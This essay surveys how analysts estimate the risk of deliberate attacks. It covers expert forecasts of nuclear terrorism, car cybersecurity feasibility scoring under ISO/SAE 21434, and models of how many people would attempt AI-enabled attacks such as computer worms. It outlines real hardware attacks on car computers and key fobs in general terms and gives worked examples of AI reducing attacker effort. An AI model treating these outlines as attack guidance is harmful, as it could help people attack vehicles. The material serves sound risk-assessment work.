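*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) offers a rare chance to compare old forecasts with events. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 specialists in security and the spread of such weapons. Eighty-five replied. Lugar stressed that the survey was not a scientific poll.

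The median respondent put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 10% over five years and 20% over ten. These answers are consistent, since 10% over five years implies 19% over ten at a constant rate. But individual answers varied widely. Over five years, six respondents put the chance at or near zero and nine put it at 50% or more.

No nuclear attack took place in the ten years after the 2005 survey. The median respondent had put the risk of an attack at 20%, which gave this outcome an 80% chance. Someone who put the risk at 1% would have given it a 99% chance. The result favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.24, which is too little to show that 20% was unreasonable at the time.

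One respondent looked back at the five-year forecasts a few months before the period ended, in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). An event does not become more likely just because the forecast period is running out. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over five years leaves about a 1% chance for the last six months. The title wrongly makes it sound as though everything in the forecasts had to happen in the months that remained.

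Other questions in the survey are much easier to score. When asked how many more countries would get nuclear weapons within ten years, 60 of 77 respondents said between two and five. At most one did. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, but it had already claimed to have one before the survey came out. Only the eight respondents who expected fewer than two were right. This suggests that the group was too pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. It is only weak evidence that they were also too pessimistic about attacks, because governments and terrorists face different obstacles.

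Lugar also suggested that the chance of some attack with a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon was as high as 70% over ten years. He warned that the separate risks were not independent, so nobody could simply combine them with a formula. Such an attack did happen within that period, in August 2013, when sarin gas killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. But it was a chemical attack in a civil war, so it is little help in judging the estimates for nuclear or biological terrorism.

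News coverage soon presented the figures without their context. AFP's *Survey Of Weapons Experts Finds Sharp Rise In Chance Of Nuclear Attack* (2005) opened with a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within a decade. That was the mean, which a minority of very high answers had pulled well above the median of 20%. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's catalogue of writing about the survey (2024) includes a news post by the environmental organisation Bellona Foundation, with a web address that gives a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act". Lugar's 70% covered attacks with any of the four types of weapon, whether or not the attacker was a terrorist.

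### A regulator that left sabotage out

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from the safety goals in its 1986 policy statement because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. The goals did set numerical limits for the risk from reactor accidents. For people living near a plant, for example, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.

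A study of sabotage for the NRC faced a similar difficulty. It measured the benefit of changes to a plant's design by how much they would reduce the frequency of core melts, whether from accidents or from deliberate acts. It did not use design-basis threat assessments, which examine whether a plant could repel an attacker of a specified strength, because these contain no information about how often such an attacker would appear.

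Despite the exclusion, plants still had to protect against sabotage under the NRC's separate security requirements. But the policy statement also said that the commission intended to keep the risk of sabotage at its present "very low" level. The commission was judging the size of a risk that it had just said it could not measure. It had a rough estimate in mind, but nobody could check that estimate because the commission expressed it only in words.

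### The case for giving a number

Words such as "low" and "significant" hide disagreement. Two officials can both call a risk low when one means one in ten and the other one in ten thousand, and they may never notice. If they give numbers, they will see the difference and can ask each other for reasons. They can also say how much new evidence has changed their minds, for instance from 1% to 3%, whereas a risk they had called "significant" would probably still be "significant". If Lugar had asked only whether nuclear weapons were likely to spread, nobody could have worked out that eight respondents were right.

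Decisions also depend on probabilities, even when nobody states them. Suppose an AI developer could halve the chance of an attack that would cost £10 billion by adding a safeguard that costs £2 million a year. The safeguard pays for itself if

p × 0.5 × £10 billion > £2 million,

where p is the annual probability of the attack without the safeguard. This is true whenever p is above 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years. A developer who cares only about expected cost and rejects the safeguard is acting as if p were lower than that.

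The calculation doesn't require an exact probability. An analyst who is unsure whether p is 0.1% or 1% can recommend the safeguard either way, because both values are above the threshold. But if experts' estimates range from one in a million to one in ten, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the analyst has to find out why the experts disagree or choose on other grounds. A developer that rejects the safeguard doesn't necessarily think p is low. It might expect attackers to find a way around the safeguard, in which case it disputes the 0.5 assumed for the safeguard's effectiveness rather than p.

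These arguments support stating a number, but they do not make the number accurate. For that, somebody has to compare forecasts with outcomes.

### From software flaws to epidemics

Such comparisons are possible for some kinds of deliberate harm. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit each publicly listed software flaw within the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams publishes new estimates every day. Hundreds of thousands of flaws are listed and attackers exploit many of them, so each month provides many outcomes to compare with the estimates.

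Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 flaws a 10% chance of being exploited, and attackers exploit 100 of them. The forecaster is well calibrated. When the flaws are independent of each other, chance alone would rarely take the number outside 80 to 120. If attackers had exploited 200, it would have been obvious within a month that the forecaster was wrong by a factor of two. The same error in an annual estimate for a very rare attack could go unnoticed for centuries.

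A good forecaster should also be able to tell dangerous flaws from harmless ones. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, takes account of this. It is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The forecaster who gave 10% to every flaw scores 0.09. A second forecaster gives 50% to 180 of the flaws, of which attackers exploit 90, and about 1.2% to the other 820, of which they exploit 10. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.055 and is far more useful to someone who has time to fix only 180 flaws. Experts who forecast frequent events can be compared in the same way.

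Exploiting a flaw is as deliberate as releasing a pathogen, and attackers can switch to another flaw when defenders fix the first. Probabilities can still be tested here because there are many attackers and many flaws, and because the forecaster can revise the estimates daily. But the test covers only exploitation that someone detects, and it provides little information about severity. A forecaster who predicts well which flaws attackers will use may have no idea how often those attacks will shut down a hospital or a power grid.

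For the gravest attacks, analysts sometimes extrapolate from smaller ones. JASON tried this with data on terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2006, which a team led by the researcher Aaron Clauset had analysed. The data included 9,101 attacks that killed at least one person. Their sizes roughly followed a power law, a curve on which very large events are rare but much less rare than on the familiar bell curve. JASON estimated that the probability of a deadly attack killing at least x people was

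P(x) = (2.17 ÷ 1.38) × x^(−1.38).

On this curve, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 24 times rarer. The formula gives a probability of 0.000028 that a deadly attack kills at least 2,749 people, the number who died in New York on 11 September 2001. With about 2,400 deadly attacks in a decade, the expected number of attacks on that scale is 0.07, which JASON converts into a chance of about 7% per decade. The curve also gives a 23% chance of at least one such attack between 1968 and 2006, so the attack on New York was less of an outlier than it seems.

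*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) takes a similar approach, related to methods that seismologists and insurers use for natural disasters. It is also meant only to produce broad, long-term estimates.

JASON used its own estimate as an exercise in finding weak assumptions. The calculation treats the number of attacks per year as constant. It also fits one curve to attacks with bombs, guns and other weapons, although each type has its own pattern. Above all, it relies on past attacks, so it cannot account for a weapon that terrorists have not yet used. If terrorists obtained a nuclear bomb, the risk of a very large attack could be much higher than estimated.

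JASON asks whether small biological attacks belong to the same distribution as a large-scale one, and whether there have been enough of them to estimate that distribution. Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax near Tokyo in 1993 but used a harmless vaccine strain, and in 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to several addresses in the United States. A person who posts spores may have different aims and skills from someone who tries to start an epidemic, so the first kind of attack could become more common without the second becoming more likely.

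JASON proposed to narrow the gap by collecting data on hoaxes, threats, attempts to obtain dangerous materials and failed attacks, and checking whether these correlate with successful small attacks. If they did, researchers could at least test a model on the more frequent events. But the data would be unreliable, because some groups hide their work and others exaggerate it. Any link between small attacks and an epidemic would also remain an assumption until an epidemic occurred.

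### Numbers with their evidence attached

Aven and Renn took a position between the two sides in a 2009 article on terrorism risk. They define risk as uncertainty about an activity's consequences, combined with the severity of those consequences. Under this definition, a probability is only one way to describe the uncertainty, and it can hide how much the analyst doesn't know. They argue that terrorism analysis should be semi-quantitative, using numbers where they are informative but also describing in words the possible scenarios and the uncertainties behind each number.

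Suppose two analysts both report a probability of 1% a year. The first is forecasting whether a type of software flaw will be exploited and has thousands of similar cases to draw on. The second is forecasting an epidemic and has multiplied six guesses together. Aven and Renn's approach would also require the second analyst to list the guesses, say which affect the result most, and describe what could make them wrong. A decision-maker might then accept the first figure, but ask whether a decision based on the second would change if the true figure were ten times higher or lower.

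The approach provides no rule for combining the number with the description, so two decision-makers can read the same assessment and reach different conclusions. Anyone using a risk graph still has to choose a branch and cannot enter written caveats instead.

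## Rating how hard an attack is instead of how likely it is

Security engineers face the same lack of data when they judge how well a product resists attack. Many rate how much effort an attack would take instead of how likely it is. A lock that an expert needs six months to open is better than one a beginner can open in an afternoon, however likely a burglary is.

Researchers can also measure effort before any crime takes place. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes researchers who extracted the software from a car's instrument cluster by disturbing its power supply while it checked their authorisation. This took them about three days and 300,000 attempts. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment to check those figures, but nobody can rerun a decade to check an estimate of how likely a terrorist attack was.

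*Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, argues more broadly that probabilities can describe random failures but not deliberate attacks, because "attackers don't roll dice". The daily forecasts of which software flaws attackers will exploit are a counterexample. itemis also assumes that a motivated attacker carries out a step as soon as they have the means to. This is a cautious assumption when designing defences, but it is still a claim about behaviour, and it doesn't establish how many motivated attackers there are.

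### From certified products to cars

The effort score comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, uses a score called attack potential. An evaluator gives an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and adds them up. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists five bands for the attack potential required: basic (up to 9 points), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond-high (25 or more).

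Two research projects, EVITA and HEAVENS, brought this kind of rating to cars. In *Automotive Cybersecurity*, Lautenbach (2025), who helped develop HEAVENS, traces how such ratings entered the standards. The engineering association SAE International included them among the example methods in a 2016 guidebook. In 2021, SAE and the International Organization for Standardization replaced the guidebook with a joint standard for vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434. Its introduction, written before today's AI models existed, describes "evolving attack methods" as something engineers must keep up with (ISO/SAE, 2021). A United Nations regulation now requires manufacturers to assess the cybersecurity risks of a new type of vehicle before they may sell it. The regulation has applied in full since July 2024 and binds manufacturers in at least 54 countries.

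The car standard reverses the labels because it rates attack feasibility, which is high when an attack takes little effort. An attack that requires "high" attack potential under the Common Criteria therefore has "low" feasibility under the car standard.

### The five factors and their points

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but an annex offers three example methods. Breier and Hou reproduce the points for the one based on attack potential:

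| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
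| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

The analyst adds up the points. A sum of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Xie and Wang (2026) give the same points and sums in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, except that their 4-point level for elapsed time extends to three months.

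Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain the other factors as EVITA used them. A proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, while an expert also knows the relevant algorithms, hardware and attack techniques. Knowledge of the item means information about the particular product, which might be public, shared only between organisations, or available to a handful of people. The window of opportunity describes the attacker's access to the item. An owner can work on their own car indefinitely, but a thief may have only minutes. Attackers can obtain specialised equipment fairly easily, but bespoke equipment has to be made for the purpose.

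### From feasibility to a risk value

To get from feasibility to risk, the analyst also rates how much the attack would harm road users if it succeeded. This impact can be negligible, moderate, major or severe, and it covers safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy. A matrix then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with major impact has a risk value of 1 if its feasibility is very low and 4 if it is high. With severe impact, the values are 2 and 5. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly act on risks with a value of 3 or more.

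The analyst has rated only the effort an attack takes, and nobody has estimated its probability. Some writers still treat the risk value as the product of frequency and severity used in functional safety, which it resembles. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) assigns a risk value of 4 to an attack because its impact is major and the "likelihood" of its path is high. Xie and Wang write that the assessment considers the probability that the threat will occur.

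Most threats can come about in several ways, and the easiest one determines the rating. This fits an attacker who looks for the weakest point, like the attacker in the attacker-defender models. It also means a threat with fifty easy routes gets the same rating as a threat with one easy route.

Some attack paths have several steps, all of which the attacker must complete. EVITA gives the whole path the feasibility of its hardest step, so help with an easier step does not change the rating. This is reasonable if one difficult step stops nearly everyone, but less so if there are ten steps that each take a month, because the attacker needs ten months to complete them all. itemis instead says that the efforts of required steps add up.

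### Two simpler methods

The standard's attack-vector method bases the feasibility rating only on the attacker's distance from the target. The rating is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

The remaining method borrows part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scheme for rating software flaws. The analyst calculates exploitability as

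E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where V depends on the attack vector, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U on whether a user has to do something. Feasibility is very low if E is 1.05 or less. For physical access, V is 0.20. Breier and Hou calculate that even with the most favourable values for the other three (0.77, 0.85 and 0.85), E reaches only 0.91. Every physical attack is therefore in the lowest band.

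A secret key that anyone can read through an open maintenance port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a chip that specialists have tested against attack. Breier and Hou also examined ten published attacks on car components, all of which required physical access and succeeded. Both methods rate the feasibility of all ten as very low. The ten were selected because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks work, but they do show that the need for physical access is a poor measure of difficulty.

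Only the method based on attack potential has inputs for time and skill. An AI model that saved an attacker months of work would not change the attack-vector rating, and it could not raise a physical attack above the lowest CVSS band.

### One attack with and without AI assistance

The following illustration starts from a type of attack that Breier and Hou rated. The effect of AI in it is invented.

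The target is the gateway computer that connects a car's internal networks. When it starts, it checks that its software is genuine. A well-timed electromagnetic pulse can make the computer skip this check and run the attacker's software. The attacker buys a spare unit and can practise on it without a time limit. Breier and Hou estimate that the first person to do this would need up to six months, an expert's skill and specialised equipment, but no secret information.

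Now suppose an AI model helps plan the experiments, write the control software and interpret the results, so that a proficient person can finish in a month.

| Factor | Expert, six months | Proficient person with AI, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 27 | 11 |
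| Attack feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value if the impact is major | 1 | 4 |

The rating rises from the bottom of the scale to the top. A company that acts on risk values of 3 or more would have ignored the attack before but would now have to deal with it. AI affects the rating only by reducing the time and skill the attacker needs. A model that anyone can subscribe to counts as standard equipment and adds no points.

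The shorter time accounts for 13 points of the 16-point drop. If AI saved time but the work still needed an expert, the sum would be 14 and the feasibility medium. If AI replaced the expert but saved no time, the sum would be 24 and the feasibility low. A proficient person who needed five weeks would get 17 points for time and 24 in total, so one extra week past the one-month boundary would reduce the feasibility from high to low.

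The result also depends on which table the analyst uses. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, attribute a different time scale to ISO/SAE 21434, with 1 point for a month and 4 for six months. The scale that Abouelnaga and Jakobs give for EVITA has 4 points for a month and 10 for six months. With the other points and the thresholds unchanged, the illustration comes out like this:

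| Source of the time scale | Expert, six months | Proficient person with AI, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Breier and Hou | 27, very low | 11, high |
| Abouelnaga and Jakobs | 20, low | 11, high |
| Röttgermann and colleagues | 14, medium | 8, high |

All three versions end with a rating of high, but they differ on how safe the car was before AI. The first row is the best supported, because Breier and Hou take their points from the annex of the 2021 standard, and Xie and Wang confirm the 17 points for six months.

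HEAVENS leaves out elapsed time because its developers considered it less important than the other factors. It scores the remaining four from 0 to 3 and uses the total to set a threat level. The expert's attack gets 2 points for expertise and 1 for equipment, and the AI-assisted attack gets 1 for each. Their totals, 3 and 2, are both in the "high" band, so the AI's help doesn't change the threat level.

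Röttgermann and colleagues defend the omission by comparing HEAVENS with attack potential over all 256 combinations of the four shared factors. They set the score for time at half the sum of the other four scores. They report that the ratings agreed in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. Their tables contradict the second claim. For example, a layman with standard equipment might be able to carry out an attack, but only with strictly confidential information and difficult access. Their formula gives this attack 31.5 points, which is very low feasibility, but HEAVENS gives it 6 points, which they translate as medium.

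The formula is also a poor fit for AI assistance. In the illustration, it would give the expert's six months 5 points instead of 17. It could not represent an AI model that shortened the work without changing the skill, knowledge, access or equipment the attacker needed.

### What adding the points assumes

The levels of each factor are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. An expert is more skilled than a proficient person, who is more skilled than a layman, but the two gaps aren't necessarily equal. Adding points requires a way to convert between, say, months and skill, which an order alone doesn't provide.

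In the standard's example, an attack that needs six months instead of one scores 13 more points, while one that needs a team of experts instead of a layman scores only 8 more. HEAVENS gives every factor the same weight. The widths of the bands are also a choice. High feasibility covers 14 possible sums, medium covers six and low covers five. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) criticises the standard's weights as too rigid for the variety of systems in a car. But the weights are only examples, and a company may replace them, though it would then have to decide what evidence to base the new ones on.

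For the same reason, analysts cannot convert the rating into a frequency. Unlike a step between safety integrity levels, a step in feasibility does not represent a fixed ratio. The fall from 27 to 11 points in the illustration doesn't show whether the attack has become twice or a thousand times as likely. Replacing the demand rate in Wass's division with a feasibility score would give a meaningless result.

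An analyst can compare some attacks without using the points. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more of any factor. The AI-assisted attack takes less time and skill than the expert's, and the same access, knowledge and equipment, so it is at least as feasible under any sensible weights. The analyst can be confident about the direction of the change, though its size depends on the scoring table.

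But dominance cannot rank every pair of attacks. If one attack requires a month of skilled work and another requires a stolen document, neither dominates, so the analyst again has to decide how much skilled work is as hard as getting the document.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Elapsed time and expertise can fall sharply once somebody publishes an attack. The first attacker has to discover where to aim the electromagnetic pulse and when to fire it. A follower can start from the published procedure and needs only to adjust it to the target. Breier and Hou estimate that this reduces the work from as much as six months to a week, although it still takes an expert. They also vary the attacker's access:

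| Attacker | Sum | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with a spare unit | 27 | Very low |
| Follower with their own car or a spare unit | 11 | High |
| Follower working in a garage | 15 | Medium |
| Follower who has to reach someone else's car unnoticed | 21 | Low |

The same weakness in the same computer can have any of the four ratings. The follower with a spare unit gets 11 points, the same as the AI-assisted attacker in the illustration, so on this scale a published method can have the same effect as a capable assistant.

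The gap in difficulty between discovering an attack and repeating it can be even wider. In 2008, researchers recovered secret keys from a car's remote control and its receiver by measuring the devices' power consumption. One was a key that the manufacturer used across its products. With that key, an attacker could copy a remote control after overhearing only two of its messages.

The certification scheme for smart cards separately rates the effort to create an attack and show that it works (identification) and the effort to use it on another card once the method is known (exploitation). ISO/SAE 21434 uses a single rating for both.

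A feasibility rating can overstate how hard an attack is for someone using a device that another person built. In *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, Pickford, Attale and colleagues rate an attack on a Tesla key fob. The attacker sends a malicious update to the owner's fob over Bluetooth, makes the fob release an unlocking code, enters the car and pairs a new key with it. The attack scores 14 points, which is medium feasibility. Three of those points are for knowledge of the fob, but Pickford and colleagues note that only the person who builds the attack device needs that knowledge. Without those points, the attack scores 11 for a thief who uses a finished device, which is high feasibility.

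Breier and Hou propose to rate a hardware attack by how hard it is for a follower, unless evidence shows that every attacker would have to start from scratch. Cars stay in use for well over a decade, which is long enough for a method to spread. They also propose to treat a component as having no resistance to attack until the supplier provides evidence of it, and to require test results for the most serious cases. This prevents a company from assuming that an attack will take six months just because nobody has tried it. The drawback is that untested components look easy to attack even if they aren't. Breier and Hou also haven't yet studied whether their rules would demand too much testing in practice.

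Separate ratings would also clarify how AI affects the difficulty of an attack. A model that helps experts discover new attacks reduces the effort of identification, while one that guides a beginner through a published attack reduces the effort of exploitation and may put the attack within reach of many more people.

### One score, different attackers

Analysts can rate similar attacks very differently. Pickford and colleagues give 31 points, meaning very low feasibility, to an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to get past the password protecting a car computer's start-up mode. Breier and Hou give an attack of the same kind 11 points, meaning high feasibility. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the attacker. Pickford and colleagues assume difficult access and confidential knowledge, while Breier and Hou assume an owner who works on their own car with public information.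 Pickford and colleagues also define elapsed time differently, as the time since the attack was published.

Software can make the scoring more uniform. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that scores each attack method on the five factors and combines the results. But someone still has to decide which attacker to assume and what help that attacker has.

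Even when analysts agree on a score, it doesn't measure how many people want to carry out the attack. EVITA lists possible motives, including insurance fraud, gaining a reputation as a hacker and mass terrorism. Analysts use this list to think of attacks, but the motives don't affect the score.

Consider two invented attacks that each score 11. The first takes a proficient person a month with specialised equipment (4 + 3 + 4). The second takes a layman less than a day with ordinary tools, but requires strictly confidential information (11). Suppose 50,000 people could carry out the first attack and 20 employees could carry out the second. If one capable person in 10,000 tries in a given year, the first attack would be attempted five times a year and the second once every 500 years. The attempt rates differ by a factor of 2,500 even though the feasibility rating is the same. An AI model could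 add many people to the first group, but nobody to the second unless it revealed the confidential information.

Oberti and colleagues found a real case in which a common attack gets a low feasibility rating. Car owners often reprogram the computer that controls their engine, to improve performance or save fuel. The attack-vector method rates this reprogramming as low feasibility because it requires physical access, but owners have unlimited access to their cars and a reason to do it.

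To remedy this, they estimate the market for an attack by multiplying the number of potential attackers by the price they would pay. They also adjust the feasibility ratings using Twitter posts about particular modifications. When they counted only recent posts, the car's diagnostic port replaced physical access as the most feasible route. Using posts this way can work for engine tuning because owners discuss it openly and companies advertise it, but people planning a serious crime have good reason not to post about it.

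## How many people would try, and what deters them

To get a yearly rate of successful attacks, which a feasibility score cannot provide, an analyst has to estimate how many people would try, how often each would try, and how often they would succeed.

### A rate built from people

Analysts divide threat actors into groups with similar skills and motives, such as lone individuals and criminal gangs. For each group k, they multiply the number of actors N, the attempts a that one actor makes per year, and the probability s that an attempt succeeds. The sum over all groups is the expected number of successful attacks per year:

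λ = Σ Nₖ × aₖ × sₖ

The chance of at least one success in a year is then

1 − exp(−λ).

Suppose 1,000 lone individuals each make 0.01 attempts per year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Then λ is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01, and the chance of a successful attack is about 1% a year. If 20 organised groups also each try once every 20 years and succeed 5% of the time, they add 0.05 to λ, five times as much as the individuals, and the chance rises to 5.8%.

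The exponential formula holds if attempts succeed or fail independently and the rate is known and steady during the year. When λ is small, the probability of at least one success is almost the same as the rate. At a rate of one success per year, the probability is only 63%, because some years have several successes and others have none.

N × a corresponds to the demand rate in functional safety, but the analyst has to decide what counts as an attempt. A person who asks a chatbot one question about explosives has tried in some sense, and so has a person who works on a bomb for a year. If the analyst counts both, a is higher and s is lower, and their product stays the same. It would be a mistake to multiply the number of casual enquiries by the success rate of determined attackers.

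The average success rate can also mislead, because the people who try may be more or less skilled than average. In the example, 1,000 people make ten attempts a year between them, and the average person would succeed one time in 1,000, so λ is 0.01. If the people who try are a tenth as likely to succeed as the average person, λ falls to 0.001, and if they are ten times as likely, it rises to 0.1.

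*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) estimates the number of attackers (N) separately from how often each one attacks (a), because AI can give more people a reason to attack and can also let existing attackers work faster.

### What past attacks show

The history of computer worms shows how much the number of recorded attacks can differ from the number of people willing to attack. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another without further help from the attacker. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines 17 major worm attacks, using data collected by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen took place between 1999 and 2004, and individual hackers seem to have launched most of them. Only four came later, the last two in 2017, when North Korea launched WannaCry and Russia launched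 NotPetya.

From 2003, Microsoft filtered email more strictly and changed how Windows installed updates, which raised the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti conclude that less skilled hackers lost the ability to launch major worms. Many individuals may have stopped trying because success looked impossible. If AI restored their ability, the years before 2005 would be a better guide to how many would try than the years after, which suggest a rate near zero.

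Even the data from those years give only the product of the three factors. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyist hackers today. Suppose there were as many then, and that they caused one major worm attack a year. Perhaps one hobbyist a year tried and was certain to succeed, or perhaps 1,000 tried and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance. We can't tell which from the data, because Johansmeyer counted only worms that a public source blamed for more than $800 million in damage, which leaves out the failures. The difference matters because if AI made every attempt succeed, there would still be one attack a year in the first case, but 1,000 in the second.

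In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. WannaCry and NotPetya both used them within two months. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment, which suggests that a lack of such tools had been holding attackers back. Anyone could obtain the tools, but only states launched major worms with them, which is some evidence that hobbyists are less eager to launch worms than the early worms suggest. But hobbyists may have lacked other skills, or launched worms too small to appear in Johansmeyer's data.

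### What arrests and account bans miss

Criminal records cover only people whom the authorities have identified. Halstead and Righetti list the type of attacker as unknown or uncertain for nine of the 17 worms. Terrorist groups are easier to trace when they claim responsibility, and Halstead and Righetti argue that a terrorist group would probably have claimed any of the unexplained worms it had launched. But a group that gives up on an attack while planning it may leave no record.

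AI developers can see some attempts much earlier, when people ask a model for help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail. It found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, so the figure excludes users whom neither method detected.

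It would be wrong to use 832 as N or as N × a, because one person can open several accounts, many rule violations are not attempts at serious harm, and other people use a competitor's model or no AI at all. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, counts networks instead. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024. The two companies' figures cannot simply be added, because a network may use many accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes people who use different models at different stages of an operation, so the same people could appear in both figures.

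The published case studies are not a representative sample either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic said these were its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, according to the radio station WDBO. Only one case involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It was a case of distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. There could be so few cases because the safeguards on those models discouraged people, because fewer people had access to them, or because Anthropic missed the misuse.

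The reports are more useful as evidence of how AI changes the factors. In 2025, OpenAI saw attackers adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, which would raise a. WDBO reported that by September 2026, Anthropic was warning that lone individuals could create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. That would raise s for people who previously had no chance, and it would probably raise N too.

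### Asking experts

When records are this incomplete, analysts ask experts. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, combines expert judgement with case studies and comparisons with similar events. In their study of worms, Halstead and Righetti, also at GovAI, asked 4 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that at least one member of each group would launch a data-destroying worm within a year if able to. The question covers people who do not try at present because they expect to fail. Halstead and Righetti also gave their own estimates.

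| Threat actors | Estimated number | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyists | about 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of 10 experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level teams of 100 | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level teams of 1,000 | about 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

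The answers for teams of ten differ even more when converted from probabilities to rates. If attempts come at a steady rate, a 4% chance of at least one attempt in a year corresponds to 0.04 attempts a year, and a 90% chance corresponds to 2.3. The second rate is more than 50 times the first, which would change a safety integrity level by one or two steps.

The agreement about hobbyists may also be misleading, because similar probabilities near 100% can correspond to very different numbers of attempts. At a steady average rate, a 90% chance of at least one attempt in a year corresponds to 2.3 expected attempts and a 99% chance to 4.6, while a respondent who expected a hundred would have to answer almost 100%. Halstead and Righetti translate their own figure into one attack a year, but that rate would mean only a 63% chance of any attack in a given year. An analyst who needs N × a should ask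 for the expected number of attempts rather than the chance of at least one.

Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in their estimates for teams and states because there are few past cases to learn from. For example, they reason that North Korea could probably have launched a major worm between 1998 and 2009 but did not, and conclude that the risk from similar states was at most 8% a year. Twelve years without an attack is too little evidence for so low a limit, because even if the chance had been 20% a year, there would have been no attack in twelve years about 7% of the time.

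### Punishment and better alternatives

Some people who could carry out an attack decide against it. In 2008, a Ukrainian criminal group released the Conficker worm, which infected about 10 million machines. Halstead and Righetti recount that the worm attracted so much attention from security specialists that the group never used the machines for a major attack. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Because of such cases, Halstead and Righetti give teams of ten only a 4% chance.

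Fear of punishment does little to stop an attacker that already faces heavy sanctions, such as North Korea. But it may have little reason to repeat WannaCry, because other crimes pay better. The bitcoin addresses connected with the worm received only about $250,000, partly because of mistakes in the code. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. If worms made more money, the attempt rate might therefore rise even if they were no easier to build.

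### When one factor changes the others

The formula multiplies N, a and s, which may not change independently. If an attack becomes easier, more people may decide that it is worth trying. Murray and colleagues ask experts how AI would affect the frequency of attacks, and tell them to consider whether AI would entice less sophisticated attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the same method to nine cyberattack scenarios.

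Its tentative results, published in December 2025, suggest that AI increases the risk by raising the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and that no single factor dominates.

The effects multiply. In the example of the 1,000 individuals, λ started at 0.01:

| Effect of an easier attack | λ | Chance of a success per year |
|---|---|---|
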